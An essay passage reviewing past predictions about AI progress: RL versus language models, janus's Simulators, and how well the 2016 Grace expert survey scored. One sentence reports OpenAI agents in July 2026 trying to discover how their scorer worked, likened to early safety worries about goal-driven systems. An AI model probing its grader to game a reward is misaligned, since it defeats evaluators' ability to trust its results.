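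Irpan expected transfer to come late. He called it "absolutely the future", once agents could learn single tasks reliably. Language models did this in the opposite order. GPT-3 could attempt a huge range of tasks while it was still mediocre at most of them, and reliability came later, largely through RL. (Irpan has since revised his timing. In posts of 2020 and 2024 he brought forward his estimates of when AGI would arrive.)

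The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* makes the narrower criticism that most RL agents start with no knowledge. It compares them to someone who has never played any game and learns a board game by losing thousands of times because nobody will explain the aim. The criticism has held up well for office work and mathematics, but not for games like Go.

Many writers on AI safety shared this assumption about the route to advanced AI. In the 2010s they compared agents that pursue goals in the world, "genies" that carry out one order at a time, and "oracles" that only answer questions. Much of their concern was about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal too well. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus, argued that GPT models fit none of these types. Theorists had thought hard about where RL would lead if pushed to its limit, but surprisingly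 little about where prediction would. In janus's account, a GPT model is a simulator that can produce characters with goals without having those goals itself. For example, if the model continues a story about a detective and a thief, it writes one character who wants to solve the crime and another who wants to get away.

This correction was useful for the models of 2022, which had learned almost entirely by prediction, but it applies less well to models that have since been trained extensively for reward. The OpenAI agents that in July 2026 tried to find out how their scorer worked look much more like the systems the earlier writers worried about. Those writers were wrong about what the first general systems would be like, but they may have been right about what RL would later do to them.

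The opposite mistake was to think that RL was no longer important. Altman came close to this in December 2018, when he planned to treat model-free RL as finished after one last Dota tournament. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT with the same model-free algorithm it had used for the Dota bot.

The belief that a bigger pretrained model would be enough by itself has fared no better. GPT-3's developers doubted it in 2020, and *Simulators* said only that prediction might create AGI "or its foundation". DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero suggest that prediction creates the foundation, since RL added so much to what pretraining had supplied. Results in mathematics also count against the idea that RL needs a game-like setting. *Visored* (2026) notes that a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, DeepMind reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad with a version of Gemini that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

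### What a fair test would need

These documents are a poor sample of what people believed. Sutskever's email is public because Musk sued OpenAI, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them. People still share Irpan's essay partly because it aged well. Somebody else at either laboratory may have predicted the whole sequence correctly in an unreleased message, and plenty of people made worse predictions that are now forgotten.

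The 2016 survey avoids much of this problem, because Grace's team chose the respondents and the questions before anyone knew the answers. Levermore scored it with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, so someone who gave each milestone a 31% chance, a figure nobody could have known in 2016, would have scored 0.215. The researchers did hardly better than a person who knew roughly how many milestones would happen but not which ones.

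Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives a stronger reason for doubt. Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and nine milestones came earlier than forecast while none came late. Three of the nine had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the median answer for when that would be possible was 2027. In the six years between surveys, the typical predicted date had moved three years later. Many respondents may have been choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than estimating a date, in which case the good results of 2016 were partly luck.

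The forecast dates also depend on how the question was worded. Alexander credits the 2016 researchers with predicting that AI would write a school essay in exactly 2023, a date that comes from asking for the year when AI would have an even chance of success. Grace's published median of 9.6 years, which also uses answers from people who gave a probability for a fixed year, falls in early 2026. Levermore, who assessed the essay milestone a few months after ChatGPT came out, judged that AI had not yet reached it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's few answers and in combining the curves.

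A fair test would therefore fix the forecasters, the deadlines and the standard for success in advance, and use judges who don't know the forecasts. It would compare the results with a simple rule, such as extending a trend. It would also ask many separate questions, because one event can decide several at once, as when ChatGPT met five of the milestones. It would follow the same people over time. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had answered in 2016, although *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes another survey that went back to some of the original group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from a panel that now records forecasts every month, which should make scoring easier in a few years.

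In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach milestones such as writing an essay or winning at StarCraft, but not which method it would use. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of these milestones would not have shown who foresaw the move from game-playing agents to language models.
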